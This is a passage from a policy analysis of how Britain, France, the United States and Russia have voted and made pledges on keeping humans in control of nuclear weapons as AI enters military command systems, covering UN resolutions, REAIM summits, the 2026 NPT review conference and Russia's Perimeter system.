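The evidence suggests that Britain, France and the United States voted against because they were unwilling to let the Assembly set terms for nuclear command, rather than because of the disarmament language. The best support for this is their vote on the agenda paragraph, where they opposed even listing the subject for discussion.

### British policy

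Britain made its own promise two months before the joint paper. In the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the government said it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It strongly encouraged other nuclear-weapon States to do the same. The phrase "regardless of any use of AI" leaves room for AI somewhere in Britain's strategic systems.

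"Political control" seems to refer mainly to who gives the order. The United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) says that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that this rule ensures political control "is always maintained". A false alarm from an AI system could mislead a Prime Minister without breaking that rule. The joint pledge covers this case because it extends to the actions that inform the decision. The British wording is firmer than the pledge in that it applies "at all times".

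British forces are also under less time pressure than the American forces described earlier. Britain has four nuclear-armed submarines and keeps at least one at sea. It says that those on patrol are at several days' notice to fire and that their missiles are not aimed at any state. The government says these arrangements are meant to allow more time for decisions. It could shorten the notice in a crisis, but a force that normally needs days to fire gains little from software that saves a few seconds in reading a radar screen. Military need therefore does not explain the British vote very convincingly.

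Britain has a more flexible rule for military AI in general than for nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence applies five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability), and in November 2024 it issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a policy that tells project teams how to follow them. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which varies with the weapon and the setting. In its paper for the UN, Britain states that rule but promises human political control of nuclear weapons without that qualification.

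Britain has actively supported the less formal initiatives. It co-hosted the 2024 REAIM summit, endorsed the Blueprint, and has backed the Political Declaration. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) notes that Britain also chaired the P5 process, the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon States, before and during the conference. One suggestion at a forum in the British Parliament in March 2026 was that Britain support work on AI, particularly to keep nuclear operations under human control, according to a summary by British Pugwash (2026), part of an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament.

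### French policy

Under French doctrine, only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons. The National Strategic Review of July 2025, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), calls the decision the President's "sole responsibility" and notes that voters elect the President directly. France has offered European partners a dialogue on how its weapons protect them, but the review rules out sharing the decision with them. On this view, human control is a matter of democratic authority, so France would have reason to insist on it even if the software never failed.

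France, unlike Britain, stresses that its forces can strike at any time. The review says that the crews "do not train to be ready: they are ready", and argues that this readiness gives the President freedom of action. It also leaves the limits of France's "vital interests" deliberately vague, so that attackers cannot calculate how far they can safely go.

France became less open about its nuclear arsenal in 2026. On 2 March, President Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop releasing figures on them. Britain had said in its draft report a year earlier that it would keep publishing a ceiling of 260 warheads. Macron's speech came four months after the committee vote and cannot have caused it, but it shows that a president can withdraw transparency about nuclear weapons. At the NPT conference in April, the French minister nevertheless called for stronger transparency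 in national reports.

The same speech, France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026), set out what France would support when it took over the P5 process that summer. The list included measures to reduce strategic risks, an end to producing material for bombs, a ban on nuclear tests and talks on strategic stability. AI was not on the list, although the item on strategic risks is broad enough to cover it. France has made the same choices as Britain in the voluntary forums, endorsing both the REAIM Blueprint of 2024 and the Political Declaration.

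### Where London and Paris differ from Washington

Of the three governments, only the United States opposed Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general. Britain had told the UN earlier that it looked forward to discussions there based on the Secretary-General's report. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association, so its position had changed. Unlike Britain and France, the United States also opposed the expert group on disarmament verification, citing its cost.

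The US vote against Mexico's text fits a wider objection to UN rules on AI. Britain and France do not seem to share that objection, so they must have objected to the nuclear subject or to what Mexico wrote about it. The joint explanation should be read with these differences in mind, because it could contain only what all three countries would accept. A sentence about AI's benefits may have been the easiest to agree on.

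### Whether the pledge has any value

Critics can say that the pledge required no sacrifice. The three states described it as long-standing policy, and it did not require them to cancel a program, change a procedure or report to anyone. Outsiders also cannot verify it. The Arms Control Association calls such commitments meaningful first steps, but points out that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice and enforce it. Egypt's delegate was blunter about the vote, regretting that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon States "still elected to turn their back".

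The usual defence of a unilateral statement is that it sets a standard others can be asked to match. The European Union used the pledge this way when it called on Russia to follow suit, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon States to endorse the principle. In 2021 a US commission on AI was still recommending that key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association listed a statement of some kind on human control from each of the five nuclear-weapon States, as well as from India and Pakistan. The pledge may have encouraged the later statements, although nobody has shown that it did. A public promise also gives a legislature or an ally something to quote if a government later seems to be handing too much control to a machine.

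The 2025 vote weakened this defence. By calling for published policies, the resolution also called on other states to match the standard, though in broader terms than the pledge. The three could have voted yes, or abstained and said they preferred their own wording. By voting no, they gave Russia and China an easy answer to any appeal to follow their example.

They could still make the pledge easier to believe without letting a rival inspect their software. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) recommends that nuclear-armed states be more open about their "fail-safe" measures, the mechanisms that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and reliable. It suggests that the three write a joint NPT working paper on these measures and share insights with their NATO allies, and that Britain tell Parliament and the public more. If the working paper explained who reviews AI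 tools before they enter the command system, and what power the reviewers have to reject them, other governments could question specific procedures rather than only a promise of human involvement.

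## The United States: from sponsor to opponent of military-AI texts

In February 2023 the United States asked other governments to adopt a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that it had written with Britain and France six months earlier. In June 2026 it did not attend a three-day UN discussion of military AI. Much of the change came with a new president in January 2025, but the sentence had already faced problems for a different reason.

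### The nuclear clause in the Political Declaration

The State Department released the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The summit's own text had fairly general aims. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the Biden administration hoped to define irresponsible conduct "in far more granular detail".

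One clause repeated the three-power pledge almost word for word. The main change was from "we will" to "states should", which turned a promise about three arsenals into advice for all states. That week, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described the clause as a central proposal. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* wrongly described it as keeping AI out of nuclear use altogether. The clause called for people to take part in every critical action, but it also allowed AI to take part.

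Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, notes that no other government publicly signed the February version. American officials then negotiated changes, mostly to single words, with possible supporters, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on 1 November 2023. The new version omitted the nuclear clause.

Depp, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, attributes the loss to the signatories, many of whom, he writes, feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would "legitimize" them. A government that wants the weapons abolished may not want to endorse a rule about the proper way to use them. Mexico addressed the same worry two years later by repeating that its measures applied only until disarmament.

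His explanation is plausible, but he names no government that objected, and officials have added little. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) comments on the November text paragraph by paragraph but does not mention the missing clause, even though Shawn Steene was a Pentagon adviser who had worked on the declaration. The reluctance cannot have been universal or permanent, because more than 60 states endorsed nearly the same sentence at the REAIM summit in 2024. Some may have found it easier to accept from a summit in Seoul than from a nuclear-armed state collecting signatures for its own text.

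The November version still covers some nuclear systems indirectly. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include programs that merge surveillance data and programs that advise leaders, so a model that reads missile-warning data would seem to qualify. Endorsing states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", train operators to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. Following this advice would make a state less likely to launch on a false alarm, but would not commit it to having a person decide on nuclear use.

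The endorsers also agreed to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. Washington was therefore already familiar with the idea of publishing policy on military AI when Mexico's resolution later asked nuclear-weapon States for something similar. The American version let each government judge what was appropriate, and the commitment was made by states that had chosen to join.

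Removing the clause helped the declaration attract support. Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, while Depp counts 31. Later that month, Vergun's Pentagon news article *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the total at 47. In 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department's arms control bureau counted 54 countries besides the United States. China and Russia were not among them.

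The United States gave up little in this trade. Depp judged that the omission would not significantly affect American policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment. But the United States lost a way to bind other states to it politically. He advised Washington to raise the clause in the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon States, where he expected Russia to resist.

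The Biden administration kept asking for human control to be a standard for every nuclear-armed state. In remarks carried by Nordot, a news site, Dean said that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He called the principle "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior".

### Law and policy at home

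The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The word "terminate" matters because someone must also be able to stop a war plan, and software that prolonged an attack could do as much harm as software that started one.

The Arms Control Association traces the phrase "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. If the operator can only intervene to stop the weapon, the human is "on the loop". Both definitions fit a missile battery better than a warning centre, where the machine produces an assessment of what a sensor has detected. The review did not specify what an officer must do with that assessment to count as in the loop.

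Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section's provision on "positive human actions" applies only to the execution of presidential decisions, whereas the posture review also covered the information the President receives before deciding. The section is a statement of policy and uses the word "should", but only Congress can repeal it, while a new administration can replace a posture review by itself.

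A stronger rule was before Congress in 2026. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027, and its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, reported it to the Senate five days later as *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A summary on the website PolicyRisk lists deciding a nuclear launch among the uses of AI that the bill would ban. Section 1638 only states a policy, so a ban would be stronger, but it would cover less of the chain leading to a launch, because a program that advised the President would not be making the decision.

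The Republican-led committee backed wider use of military AI in the same bill as a ban on machine launch decisions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, and that it also emphasises human judgement and responsibility, largely in words drafted by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026), and the two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law.

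### What the commanders want from AI

The officers who run the American nuclear forces have come to describe AI as an established part of their work. In October 2024 General Cotton said that it gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence, and he saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a House committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes both men. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll has also called for coordinating autonomous systems with human control, though in a talk that drew largely on the fighting in Ukraine.

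Neither officer proposed to let AI order a launch. The uses they describe come at the stage when people inform the President, where the American promise is hardest to interpret. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He argues that a President with little time to act could receive a list of responses generated by algorithms. The launch would comply with American policy because the President would still choose the response, but only from the options on that list.

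The plan to integrate conventional and nuclear systems could also allow AI outside the human-control promise to influence nuclear decisions. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used an AI targeting program, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets during the air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. The promise does not apply to such a program while it serves only conventional operations. If the Pentagon connects the two kinds of network, output from conventional software could inform a President's nuclear decision even though nobody had reviewed that software as part of nuclear command. John Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that merging data in this way "may create false confidence" in what leaders believe they know.

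### The Trump administration's promise

The present administration made its clearest statement on human control in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both when informing the President and when carrying out his orders to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. American officials discussed the report at a side event on 30 April.

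The 2026 wording differs slightly from Biden's. It adds "in all cases," which leaves no exception for a crisis. But the 2022 review required a human for every *action* critical to a decision, and the 2026 sentence no longer mentions individual actions. A lawyer could stretch it to mean that one officer somewhere in the warning process is enough. The drafters may simply have shortened an old formula, and the Arms Control Association reads the report as reaffirming existing policy, which seems the better interpretation.

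More detail may not follow soon. The Pentagon has chosen to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, reportedly wants to give the President more credible options for regional nuclear war. Planners would then have more options to prepare and compare at short notice, and an AI tool would be tempting for that work.

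### The turn against shared texts

The United States barely changed its promise about its own weapons when a new president took office, but its conduct towards other governments' texts changed much more, as the table shows.

| Subject | Biden administration | Trump administration from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of American nuclear weapons | Human "in the loop" (2022) | Human "in the loop" (2026) |
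| General Assembly resolution on military AI | Voted yes (2024) | Voted no (2025) |
| REAIM summit text | Endorsed (2024) | Did not endorse (2026) |
| Political Declaration | Launched it and recruited endorsers | Diplomacy stalled, according to Kimball |

The United States has explained its position most fully on the resolution in the second row. Its delegation told the First Committee in 2025 that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association links this objection to President Trump's description of AI as a race in which the United States should achieve "global dominance". It also sees the influence of technology executives, who argue that even mild international controls would hold back their companies.

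The resolution provided for three days of talks and a written summary but contained no controls, so the American objection was to where the talks might lead. That worry had some basis. At the talks, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, participants considered options ranging from exchanges of information to a legally binding ban on AI in targeting. They reached no agreement, though they largely thought further consultations would be useful.

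The United States boycotted the UN discussion rather than attend and argue against a ban. Russia, which had also voted against the resolution, sent a representative who firmly opposed any binding measure. The American absence suggests that Washington objected to the UN holding the discussion as well as to its possible outcome. The United States also missed an easy opportunity to agree with the numerous participants who stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, which is American policy.

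American impatience with UN disarmament work in general explains part of this. In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", according to the UN transcript. He blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control. He also asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to introduce them only every two or three years, to avoid repeating the same contentious votes. A government with that view would have been unlikely to welcome a new UN agenda item on any subject.

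### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome text, "Pathways to Action", was non-binding and was produced outside the UN. The United States attended but did not endorse the text, although Britain and France did. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, up from the 40 that RSIS (2026) counted in late February. That is still well below the more than 60 that endorsed the 2024 text.

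*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from the summit, quotes no American objection to human control of nuclear weapons. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That may explain why few countries signed, but it does little to explain why the United States refused. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, discusses the American refusal under the heading "America First — Safety Last?" and so treats it as part of the President's wider approach to foreign policy.

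The complaint about a global governance regime applies poorly to this summit, because REAIM cannot regulate anything and a government can endorse one of its texts and ignore the next. The refusal in A Coruña therefore suggests that Washington's reluctance is broader than it described at the UN and extends to voluntary standards among friendly states.

Nuclear weapons are unlikely to be why the United States refused to endorse the Pathways text in 2026. According to CIGI, the text drew on a report by an expert commission, whose recommendations included barring AI from authorising nuclear strikes. American policy already rules that out, and in 2024 the United States endorsed a REAIM text that contained the three-power formula. If it had objected to human control of nuclear weapons, it would have had more reason to refuse in 2024 than in 2026.

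### The 2026 NPT conference

Before the conference, observers expected the United States to resist wording on AI. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* (2026) listed "a UN role in AI-nuclear issues" among the things Washington had opposed in the First Committee and advised delegations to expect the same positions in New York. It added that the U.S. government had shown it was comfortable with diplomatic isolation.

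The prediction seems to have been wrong, at least on AI. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), written for InDepthNews, names only Russia as an opponent of the AI wording in the early drafts. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes the American delegation objecting instead to a reference to attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, a call for states to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, and a paragraph that merely noted the existence of the TPNW. By then several other states had asked for stronger language on AI in nuclear command, and the conference president had added the risks of AI to the draft.

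American restraint may not mean that the United States accepted the human-control language. Russia's objection was enough to threaten the wording, so the United States could have had doubts but kept quiet and let Russia take the blame. American diplomats also had a larger dispute to manage over Iran. Even so, the United States objected to much else at the conference, and it would probably have objected to this language too if it had considered it dangerous.

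Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw did not mention AI in his 1 May statement for the United States (2026). He said that Washington had put "concrete proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and confidence-building to the other four nuclear-weapon States that spring. He did not say what the proposals contained, so there is no way to know whether they covered AI. He plainly preferred the smaller group, presenting talks among the nuclear-weapon States as action, in contrast to coming to international forums to "simply talk".

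### A change of mind about texts

The case that Washington has become less committed to human control itself rests mainly on what it has stopped doing. Biden's officials called the principle an important norm and asked rivals to adopt it. The Trump administration has restated it in a national report and a joint explanation of vote, but Kimball finds that diplomatic efforts to advance such principles have stalled while the Pentagon speeds up its adoption of AI. The administration also voted against keeping the subject on the General Assembly's agenda, although a government that cared greatly whether Russia and Pakistan kept people in charge of their weapons might have been expected to want it discussed publicly every year.

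More evidence suggests that the administration still stands by the promise of human control. It repeated the promise in October 2025 and in the spring of 2026, though it could have let it lapse both times, and it added "in all cases" to the second version. It does not appear to have opposed the AI wording at the NPT conference, and its commanders, though enthusiastic about AI, describe it as a means of handling information.

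The UN votes are also weaker evidence of a reversal than they seem, because only one of the two US votes in 2025, the one on military AI in general, changed with the administration. Britain and France joined the United States in voting against the resolution on nuclear command, though they had not turned against UN work on military AI, so a Democratic administration might have voted no too. The Biden administration never had to vote on a text like Mexico's, but Depp notes that the United States has long resisted outright bans in this field and favoured a softer approach based on "responsible use".

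Washington's dealings with China are less conclusive. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over nuclear use. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told a reporter that "denuclearization" had come up and that he had received "a very positive response", but he did not mention AI in the exchange quoted by the Arms Control Association. Two weeks before that meeting, his administration had pressed China at the NPT conference to join talks on strategic stability and arms control. The administration is therefore willing to discuss nuclear dangers with Beijing, but it is unclear whether human control would be on the agenda.

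The United States most likely still believes that humans should decide on nuclear war, but it has changed its view of who may ask it for a commitment. It makes unilateral promises and says that it wants to negotiate with its main rivals, but since 2025 it has refused nearly every text on military AI drafted by a larger group. Direct talks let a nuclear-armed state demand something in return and keep technical details secret. So far, however, this preference has produced little. According to Kimball, the major nuclear-weapon States had yet to hold sustained talks on human control by July 2026.

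## Russia: refusal across the forums

Russia's policy on military-AI texts has hardly changed, while American policy changed with the presidency. Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025 and against Resolution 80/23, and it has endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor the REAIM texts. In the spring of 2026 it told the other NPT parties that humans have decisive control over its nuclear weapons, but a few weeks later it reportedly opposed a sentence asking all of them to keep such control.

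### The case against Resolution 80/23

Russia explained its vote on Mexico's draft on 30 October 2025, the evening before the committee voted. Its delegate, whose speech is in UN Transcripts, said that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability, meaning a balance of forces in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. He wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states because it touched on "extremely sensitive issues".

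Secrecy is a fair concern, but Mexico had asked only for voluntary reports that did not compromise national security. Russia's preference would also give little say to countries without nuclear weapons, although an accidental nuclear war would harm them too.

The delegate also called the draft premature. He said states had not agreed on what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, so any commitment would be "speculative" and open to many interpretations. He was right that the terms are unsettled, but the Assembly's main demand applies with or without AI, so a state can comply with it without defining AI. The lack of an agreed definition of human control is a more serious problem.

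Russia did not object to the resolution's request to publish doctrine or to its disarmament language, though in the same speech it rejected references to the TPNW in another draft, on aid to victims of nuclear testing. It gave no separate reason for voting against the paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda, but the vote probably follows from its view that the debate is premature and should be held elsewhere.

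Russia urged other delegations to vote no as well, but even Belarus, its close ally, only abstained.

### "Responsible use" and the right forum

On military AI in general, Russia objected to who had written the rules. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, wrote the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. According to the UN transcript *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate said the 2025 draft, like its predecessor, promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use. The draft described such use as human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. The delegate said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains no such criteria and that states had not agreed on them.

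He also argued that the draft exaggerated the dangers of AI, when AI could make weapons more effective and reduce "errors and miscalculation". He objected that it brought in human rights law and gave a role to companies, academics and campaigners. And he doubted the value of three days of talks in Geneva, since the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members, could discuss the subject at no extra cost.

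The votes he announced on individual paragraphs suggest which objections mattered most. Russia would vote against the paragraphs on responsible use, the Geneva talks and the role of outside groups. It would abstain on those applying human rights law to military AI. It would also abstain on the two paragraphs he had criticised for promoting the REAIM summits, a milder position than his criticism implied.

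Belarus made an argument close to Russia's but abstained on the whole text instead of voting no. It told the committee that the draft lacked clear definitions and that existing bodies were the right place for the work.

Ten days earlier, Vorontsov (2025) had told the First Committee, in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, that Russia considers a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons the best place to discuss military AI. Russia would also accept the Disarmament Commission for matters that no other body is discussing. Both bodies work by consensus, so Russia could block any conclusion it disliked.

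Neither body deals mainly with nuclear command. The expert group belongs to a convention on certain conventional weapons, and although Vorontsov argued that its discussions range beyond autonomous weapons, nuclear early-warning systems are far outside its mandate. The Disarmament Commission could take up the subject under its existing agenda item on emerging technologies. The subject would meet Vorontsov's own test for a suitable topic if other bodies were not covering it, but he did not propose it.

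His speech also shows that Russia does not object to every UN rule on technology. He took pride in Russia's part in creating a UN working group on information security, welcomed the permanent body that will succeed it, and said Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements there. Unlike the United States, Russia seems willing to accept global governance of a technology if it helped design the process and can block it.

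### Absence from REAIM and the Political Declaration

Vorontsov complained about new "summits" on military AI held without most UN members and without Russia, which he described as a major developer of such weapons. He said a narrow circle of states was setting standards "behind closed doors" and would then ask everyone else to approve them. He also accused expert bodies connected with this process of writing biased reports. He did not name REAIM, but the delegate who spoke on 6 November did.

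Russia may have had little choice but to miss the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The press reported at the time that the hosts had not invited Russia. Vorontsov did not say whether Russia had ever received or requested an invitation to any of the summits.

The Political Declaration differs because a government can endorse it without attending a meeting. But American officials had settled its wording with likely supporters, which is the kind of drafting Vorontsov described. The final text also lacked the nuclear clause, so Russia's failure to endorse it is almost no evidence of its view on human control over nuclear weapons.

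Russia's exclusion explains part of its record, but Russia also resisted human-control language in the General Assembly and at the NPT conference, where it was a full participant.

### What Russia has promised

Russia stated its own position in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary published shortly before the conference opened, quotes the passage. Russia says that under its military doctrine the President decides on the use of nuclear weapons, and that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the highest military and political leaders. It adds that technological progress does not affect this approach, which "remains an absolute constant".

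The commentator knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and found it encouraging, because many other states were asking the conference for language on the subject. Russia made the statement almost four years after the three Western powers published their pledge and about a year and a half after China and the United States made theirs.

The Russian sentence is broader than the three-power pledge, because "the field of nuclear weapons" could include putting forces on alert or moving warheads, whereas the Western governments promised control only over actions connected with use. But it is also weaker, because Russia promised only that human involvement would be decisive, not that people would take part in every critical action. If an AI system raised a false alarm and the President believed it, Russia could say that his judgement had been decisive, even if no officer had checked the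 alarm.

The reference to strict control by the country's top leaders may have been meant to defend Russia's deployment of nuclear weapons in Belarus, as well as to reassure other governments about machines. The NPT forbids Russia to transfer control of its nuclear weapons to another state. Elsewhere in the report, Russia insists that control of its weapons is centralised "in all cases and on a permanent basis" and that it gives this control to nobody.

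The European Union asked Russia to match the three-power pledge during the conference, after Russia had submitted its report. The EU may have thought Russia's new statement too vague, or its diplomats may have reused older wording. Russia does not seem to have answered the request directly. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, delivered to the conference on disarmament on 5 May, Belousov (2026) did not mention AI or human control. He accused the three Western powers of abandoning a joint statement on preventing nuclear war that all five nuclear-weapon States had issued in January 2022, and said this discredited their talk of reducing strategic risks. Given that view, Russia is unlikely to present its own policy as following their example.

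### Human control in the NPT drafts

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included human control in his first draft of the final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many states welcomed his call for effective human control over nuclear weapons "at all times", but several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. The draft also sought measures against risks from emerging technologies, including "interference in communications and command and control", according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

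Viet issued four revisions in a little over two weeks. The table follows the wording through them.

| Draft | Date in May 2026 | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Second week of the conference | Human control "at all times"; measures against risks from emerging technologies |
| Revision 1 | 13 May | The risks of AI added |
| Revision 2 | In time for debate on 18 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; reduction of AI risks |
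| Revision 3 | 21 May | Human control removed; "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Revision 4 | 22 May | Same general reference to emerging technologies; no human control |

The human-control wording disappeared on 21 May, a day before the conference ended. Elbahtimy compared the second and third revisions on the day the third came out and found the wording gone, although Rauf lists its removal among the changes in the final version of 22 May. The general phrase about emerging technologies stayed in the text to the end.

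Viet also cut much else, reducing the operative paragraphs from 93 in the second revision to 45 in the third. In the second, he had urged the nuclear-weapon States to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as the lowest feasible levels of alert and agreements to exchange data. In the third, he asked them only to "explore voluntary measures" and added that no single set of measures would suit everyone. He also made the document's form firmer, so that the parties would now "decide to" do what it contained. A government with doubts about human-control language would have had more reason to resist it in a decision than in a declaration of principles.

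The general phrase would not have committed anyone to keeping a human in control of anything. It did not mention AI or nuclear command. It did mention benefits alongside risks, which addressed one of the complaints that Western and Russian diplomats had made about UN texts the previous autumn.

### Who objected

Rauf names Russia as the sole opponent of the AI language in earlier drafts and writes that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". That suggests Russia offered alternatives as well as asking for deletions. He does not quote a Russian statement on the subject, and Russia does not appear to have publicly explained its objection at the conference.

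The most important talks took place in private, so the public record does not show who asked in the last days for the human-control wording to be removed. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Clock Ticks Down* that delegations debated the second revision in two open meetings on Monday 18 May but did not finish even its preamble. By Tuesday some states had asked for closed meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026). The third revision appeared on Thursday without the human-control wording.

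Russia's conduct in the open meeting is consistent with Rauf's account but does not confirm it. The transcript in the UN's *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) shows that the Russian delegate wanted to remove a reference to nuclear disarmament from a preamble paragraph on irreversibility, verifiability and transparency. He wanted these principles to apply to every obligation under the treaty, not mainly those of the nuclear-weapon States. Rauf reports similar Russian efforts to weaken language on nuclear testing and on eliminating arsenals.

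Some evidence suggests that other states helped Russia get the wording on human control removed. Elbahtimy expected the removal to ease objections from "states", in the plural, that were reluctant to accept constraints on military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that all five nuclear-weapon States worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number or role of their nuclear weapons. A commitment to human control would not have reduced either, so they may not have worked together against that wording, but nobody reports that the other four tried to save it. The association also lists two paragraphs that Viet dropped in the last round, apparently because of Russian objections. They concerned North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy.

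Russia was probably the main obstacle, since Rauf's account is specific and consistent with Russia's earlier votes. The claim that Russia was the only obstacle depends on his account alone, and that claim concerns the earlier drafts rather than the closed talks of the final week.

Russia was ready to accept the document once the wording on human control was removed. Its delegate regretted that Viet had not put the final text forward for adoption and, according to Rauf, praised it as "a serious compromise". The conference had failed mainly over Iran. Russia was willing to approve a reference to discussions about emerging technologies but apparently not a commitment to human control, even though it had just claimed to practise such control itself.

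### Perimeter

One possible explanation is that Russia already has a system, Perimeter, that human-control language would call into question. Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", dates from the last decade of the Soviet Union and was meant to ensure that Soviet forces could retaliate even if a first strike killed the country's leaders.

By the usual account, which relies heavily on former Soviet officers and designers, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

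On this account Perimeter is only partly automatic, because people still take the last step. But the system determines automatically whether an attack has happened, and the result helps determine who has authority to launch. Resolution 80/23 would cover such a system even if it contained no AI. Other governments could reasonably ask whether a few officers, cut off from their superiors and relying on sensor readings, would be in control in any useful sense. The words "at all times" in the NPT draft would have been especially awkward for Russia, because Perimeter is meant for use when normal control has broken down.

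Perimeter arguably makes a mistaken war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Russia could have used this argument to defend some automation, but it has not done so in its explanations of vote, which do not mention Perimeter.

That silence proves little, since a government would be unlikely to cite its most secret launch system to explain a UN vote. But other votes make the explanation less convincing. Russia also opposed both general resolutions on military AI, where Perimeter was not at issue, and the three Western nuclear powers, which have no known system of this kind, voted against Mexico's text. Russia also said in its national report that human involvement is continuous, which is a risky claim if it fears questions about Perimeter. The system may help explain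 why Russia promised "decisive" involvement instead of a human in every critical action, but no document or official statement connects the two.

### Bargaining with the West

Another explanation is that Russia is withholding agreement until the West offers something in return. Russian officials do link risk reduction to their wider dispute with the United States and its allies. Belousov told the conference that no plan to reduce nuclear danger could work unless states first dealt with the "root causes" of their conflict and respected each other's core interests. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia similarly describes risk-reduction measures in its national report as unable to achieve much in present conditions, and makes clear that it will not pursue them through the group of five nuclear-weapon States.

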